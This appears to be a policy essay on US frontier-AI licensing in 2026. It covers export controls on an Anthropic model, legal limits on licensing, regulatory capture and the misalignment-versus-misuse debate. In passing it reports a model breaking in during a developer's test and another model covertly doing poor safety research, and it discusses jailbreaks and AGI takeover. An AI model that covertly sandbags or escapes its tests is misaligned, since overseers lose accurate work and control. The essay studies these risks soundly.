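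In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it declined to publish it. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On October 13, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the framework evidently doesn't stop all such sharing.

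### Did the government look for misalignment?

Nothing the government has published suggests that it did. The June order requires a test of cyber capabilities and doesn't mention misalignment or biological weapons. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The dispute over Fable 5 was about a user getting past a filter, which is misuse. Anthropic reports that when the Commerce Department's testing center examined the model again, it tested the old and new safeguards.

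A test of hacking skill helps show whether a misaligned model could escape, but not whether it would try. The order also gives the government access to a model shortly before it is released to partners, when the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

The break-in by Mythos 5 during one of Anthropic's own tests shows what such a review can miss. Officials spent more than two weeks in daily talks about this model and its public version, apparently without asking about such behavior. Anthropic began looking for such cases only three weeks after the government lifted its controls. The August framework may cover more, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

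### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics with very different politics have described the system as a form of licensing. Conner also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, that called it licensing in all but name, so his two articles count as one critic's view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which takes AI risk seriously, calls it "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

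The free-market James Madison Institute and the Center for American Progress disagree about the remedy. The Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power, and prefers that companies share models voluntarily with the Commerce Department's testing center. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Conner gives two examples of what secrecy would allow, though nobody has shown that either has happened. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

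The government has a reasonable case too. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. If the jailbreak had given criminals the full abilities of Mythos 5, nineteen days without a product would have been a minor loss by comparison. Conner concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

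The June order also does some good without restricting anyone. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Some secrecy is also defensible, because developers can train to a published test and attackers could use a detailed list of a model's capabilities. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what triggers a review and how long it takes. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests using even a classified threshold only as a first screen, followed by checks on how the developer will release the model and how later training has changed it.

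On the public evidence, the shutdown of Fable 5 looks disproportionate. If the ability Amazon found was a good reason to withdraw it, the government should have withdrawn GPT-5.5 as well. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, and it is unclear whether they were punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March. Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the limits on GPT-5.6 suggested a policy for the whole industry. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order after Fable 5 had launched. Two cases are too few to show whether officials were hostile to Anthropic or were improvising.

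### What a lawful license would need

The administration could not have created a mandatory license by executive order alone. Just Security points out that it would have needed a new statute or an existing one, and the order does not invoke any existing statute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which presents itself as a starting point for further work, concludes that no agency currently has the authority to license models. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

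If the First Amendment protects models, a licensing system would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The Supreme Court imposed similar safeguards on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. The table compares these safeguards with what the government did in 2026.

| Requirement | June export controls | Voluntary framework |
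|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | A law on exports, not on releasing AI models | None, because participation is officially voluntary |
| Clear standards | None published | Classified test, unpublished framework |
| Prompt decision | No public deadline; access returned after 19 days | Up to 30 days of access, with no known deadline for a decision |
| Government justifies refusal | The letter gave no specifics | Unknown |
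| Judicial review | The company and officials settled it in private | The order creates no rights that a court could enforce |

Lawyers disagree about whether models count as speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output is not well understood as one person communicating with another. For example, a chatbot may say that Paul was the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so courts should apply their strictest test. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the question is open and that any licensing law should include protections for speech anyway.

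That seems wise, but it would move the burden of proof from the developer back to the government. Officials could still block a model that helps with a virus, because examiners can show a judge what the model produced. Misalignment would be much harder to prove. An agency that restricted the hypothetical Heron over three missing logs would have to defend that decision, and the developer could reply that nobody was hurt. Congress could reduce the problem by making refusal depend on something examiners can establish, such as the developer's failure to explain the logs.

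China's system shows what the speech protections are meant to prevent. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". Officials can decline to accept a filing, so the requirement works much like a license. The rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they do little about misalignment during testing.

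### Would large companies capture the agency?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) supports licensing but warns that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. It also notes that most machine learning experts work in industry and universities, so an agency would depend on people close to the companies. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion a year on AI, but 10% of the budget of a start-up spending $200 million.

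Some events of 2026 fit this worry. After the shutdown, Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the administration to make its review process official, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic also began drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The criteria are sensible, but the comparison with existing tools could become too lenient once several companies sell equally dangerous models, because each can then say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little.

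Closed developers could also gain from restrictions on open models. Farahany reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, warned that some calls for regulation may protect profitable business models more than they protect the public. But the August framework leaves out open models, whereas a closed developer that had captured the agency would want them restricted.

Companies' reactions and lost sales are also evidence against capture. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that companies had bet on the president's hands-off approach and were caught off guard, and that some now missed Biden-style regulation. OpenAI said the government's access process should not become the long-term default. The first two companies to lose sales were among the largest in the industry. Amazon, whose report set off the shutdown, also lost business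 because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

A company's desire for written rules is weak evidence of scheming, because an honest company that had just lost its main product overnight would want them just as much. The events of 2026 look more like officials gaining power over companies than the reverse. That could still lead to capture, since a company that needs an official's goodwill has a reason to offer something in return. The agency's record would be better evidence of capture, because it would show whether the agency ever refuses a large applicant and whether small applicants wait longer than large ones for approval of models of similar ability.

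### When the developer is the danger

Even an impartial agency would miss one kind of harm if it adopted Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, which excludes harm that the developer intends. If a chief executive used the company's model to rig an election, this definition would not count it as misuse. It would not be misalignment either, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted.

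The same problem arises with governments. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed disagreements over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB. If a government used a model for harmful surveillance of its citizens, this would count as misuse only if the developer objected, though the citizens would suffer just as much either way. A government that can withhold a license can use that power to get the developer to agree.

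Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that successful alignment makes this kind of harm easier. They consider an AGI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task and powerful enough to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it may take over, since power and resources help with almost any goal. If it is aligned, it does what some group of people wants, and those people could use it to take control covertly or to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders.

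Alignment research makes AI systems predictable and useful, which also makes them good tools for oppression. An unaligned AGI that ignores instructions or pursues other goals would be dangerous to everyone, but for the same reason, a would-be dictator could not use it to carry out a plan with many steps.

### How alignment techniques can help a bad operator

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several kinds of safety work. The table gives the main ones.

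| Technique | How it works | How it affects misuse by operators |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Makes the model more helpful to anyone, and a little further training can replace its preferences |
| Constitutional AI | An AI judges the answers instead of people | Makes it cheaper to train a model toward any goal |
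| Representation engineering | Researchers strengthen or weaken the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty | Can make a model more dishonest as easily as more honest |
| Corrigibility | The model lets people correct its goals | Lets whoever is in charge give it a harmful goal |
| Robustness | The model behaves the same way when it receives strange or hostile inputs | Makes tricking it harder, though a robust model with bad goals is also harder to fix |

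The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out.

The techniques a person can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it requests can try to trick it. Someone allowed to fine-tune it can train away some of its refusals. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has unless the weights are stolen or published. The developer has more ways to misuse a model than any customer, although most tests of safeguards focus on misuse by customers.

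Helpfulness training usually comes with training to refuse harmful requests, which partly offsets the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also acknowledge that GPT-4 refused some requests even when its designers made them. They regard this behavior as unstable because the designers can retrain the model, and a government or dictator could force them to.

### Four objections

Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AGI would try to take over. Sharadin argues that extreme power may not serve a goal any better than moderate power, and that trying to get it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that more resources always help with open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure. An AGI might also be able to seek power while pursuing its goal in other ways, just as many people get both water and exercise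 even though they need water more urgently.

Another objection is that an AGI might act on a bundle of habits picked up in training instead of consistently pursuing one goal. The reply is that planning is so useful that any system worth calling AGI would probably do it, and that the habits could include seeking power, since training selects whatever works. This reply still leaves room for a system with limited goals, or one that doesn't plan, which might be misaligned without being very likely to take over. So the two dangers tend to conflict, but they don't have to.

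A more hopeful reply to their argument is to align AGI with everyone. If a system gave weight to the interests of all people, and of any other beings whose interests matter, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that alignment therefore doesn't lead to misuse by definition. In practice, though, someone has to train the system, and that person can later replace the inclusive goals with narrower ones.

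Finally, an AGI might refuse to be misused. A system more capable than any person would probably succeed if it had a firm goal of resisting abuse. But people want assistants that do as they are told, and corrigibility research tries to make models easier to redirect. Partial success could be worse than failure if it produces a model obedient enough to carry out a complicated plan but not firm enough to reject a bad one.

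GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety research, and this was linked to ethical doubts. The case shows another difficulty with relying on a model's conscience. A model meant to resist bad orders would have to refuse openly, because its developers could not tell covert resistance from misalignment.

The argument makes a better case that alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse than that the increase is large. Nobody has measured how much any of these techniques would help a dictator, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. They do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment, which may be worth pursuing even if it always increases the risk of misuse.

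### Conditions that would bind the powerful

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect four measures to help against both misuse and misalignment: outside risk assessments before deployment, safety cases, clearer liability, and identity checks on customers. These measures don't require better control over a model's goals, so they don't give an operator more power in the way a new alignment technique might.

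An agency would still have to treat the developer as a possible adversary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal the model, not only by users. Examiners could log in with a chief executive's privileges and ask the model to help conceal an illegal operation. They would check whether the model refuses and whether a record of the request goes to someone the chief executive can't overrule. Because a developer can remove refusals through further training, the license could also require that two people approve any training run that changes a model in use and that an outside auditor receive a copy of the record.

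Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want companies to document their training well enough for the public to see how the companies balance their own interests against those of users and everyone else. If accurate, these documents could reveal that a model was trained to favor its maker.

A license should require a model to accept being shut down, because shutting a model down seldom helps anyone abuse it. The license need not require the model to pursue any new goal its operators choose. A model that always stops when told, but openly refuses to help anyone seize power, would be safer against both misuse and misalignment than one that simply obeys. Developers would still need a way to correct the model's idea of what counts as seizing power, and a dishonest developer could exploit it.

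Government use needs a separate check because an agency can't easily refuse its own president. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that legislators confirm important AI systems for the executive branch much as they confirm officials. They could consider a system's "character", or how it handles moral and legal gray areas. Character is hard to define in a statute. Confirmation would work best if a large change to the system required a new vote.

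The licensing agency would need limits. A statute could require it to publish the reasons for its decisions and its list of early partners, and forbid it from setting conditions on a model's political opinions. Granting licenses to several companies would also help, because no single company could then use its model without facing others of similar strength. But each additional license holder would add another place where thieves could steal a model or a misaligned model could escape.

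### Does licensing raise or lower the total risk?

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how licensing could affect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a misaligned AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the people in charge of an aligned AGI have a 5 percent chance of using it to cause one. Without licensing, half of AGIs would be aligned. Licensing raises that share to 90 percent, but it may also change how likely the people in charge are to abuse their power. The model leaves out misuse by outsiders.

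| Case | Chance that the system is aligned | Chance of abuse if it is aligned | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 50% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Licensing, with abuse no more likely | 90% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Licensing that concentrates power | 90% | 15% | 15.5% |
| Licensing with strong limits on operators | 90% | 2% | 3.8% |

With these numbers, licensing reduces the total risk unless it pushes the chance of abuse above about 12 percent. More generally, if licensing doesn't affect the chance of abuse, making alignment more likely helps whenever the people in charge are less dangerous than a misaligned system. Most companies and governments probably are, but a dictator with the only AGI might not be. The case for licensing is weaker if examiners can't detect misalignment. A license that concentrated power but left the share of aligned systems at 50 percent would raise the total risk from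 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

Experiments could partly measure whether a new alignment technique makes a model easier for its operators to abuse. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one with the technique, and give a red team a developer's level of access to both. Suppose the team needed 100 hours to make the ordinary copy carry out a harmful plan reliably. If it needed only 20 hours for the specially trained copy, the technique would have made abuse by operators easier. If it needed 300, the technique would have helped against both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung already ask researchers to include a short assessment of this kind of risk in alignment papers.

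We would have to learn from experience how licensing affects abuse, but a few decisions could reveal gross unfairness. Suppose that five of ten applicants had publicly opposed the administration, and that those five waited the longest. If politics did not affect waiting times, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. Ten decisions would be too few to reveal a subtler bias. The critics' models might also have been more dangerous, so the agency would have to publish comparable test scores along with the waiting times. Nobody can make that comparison for 2026, because the government has published neither its scores nor its rules.
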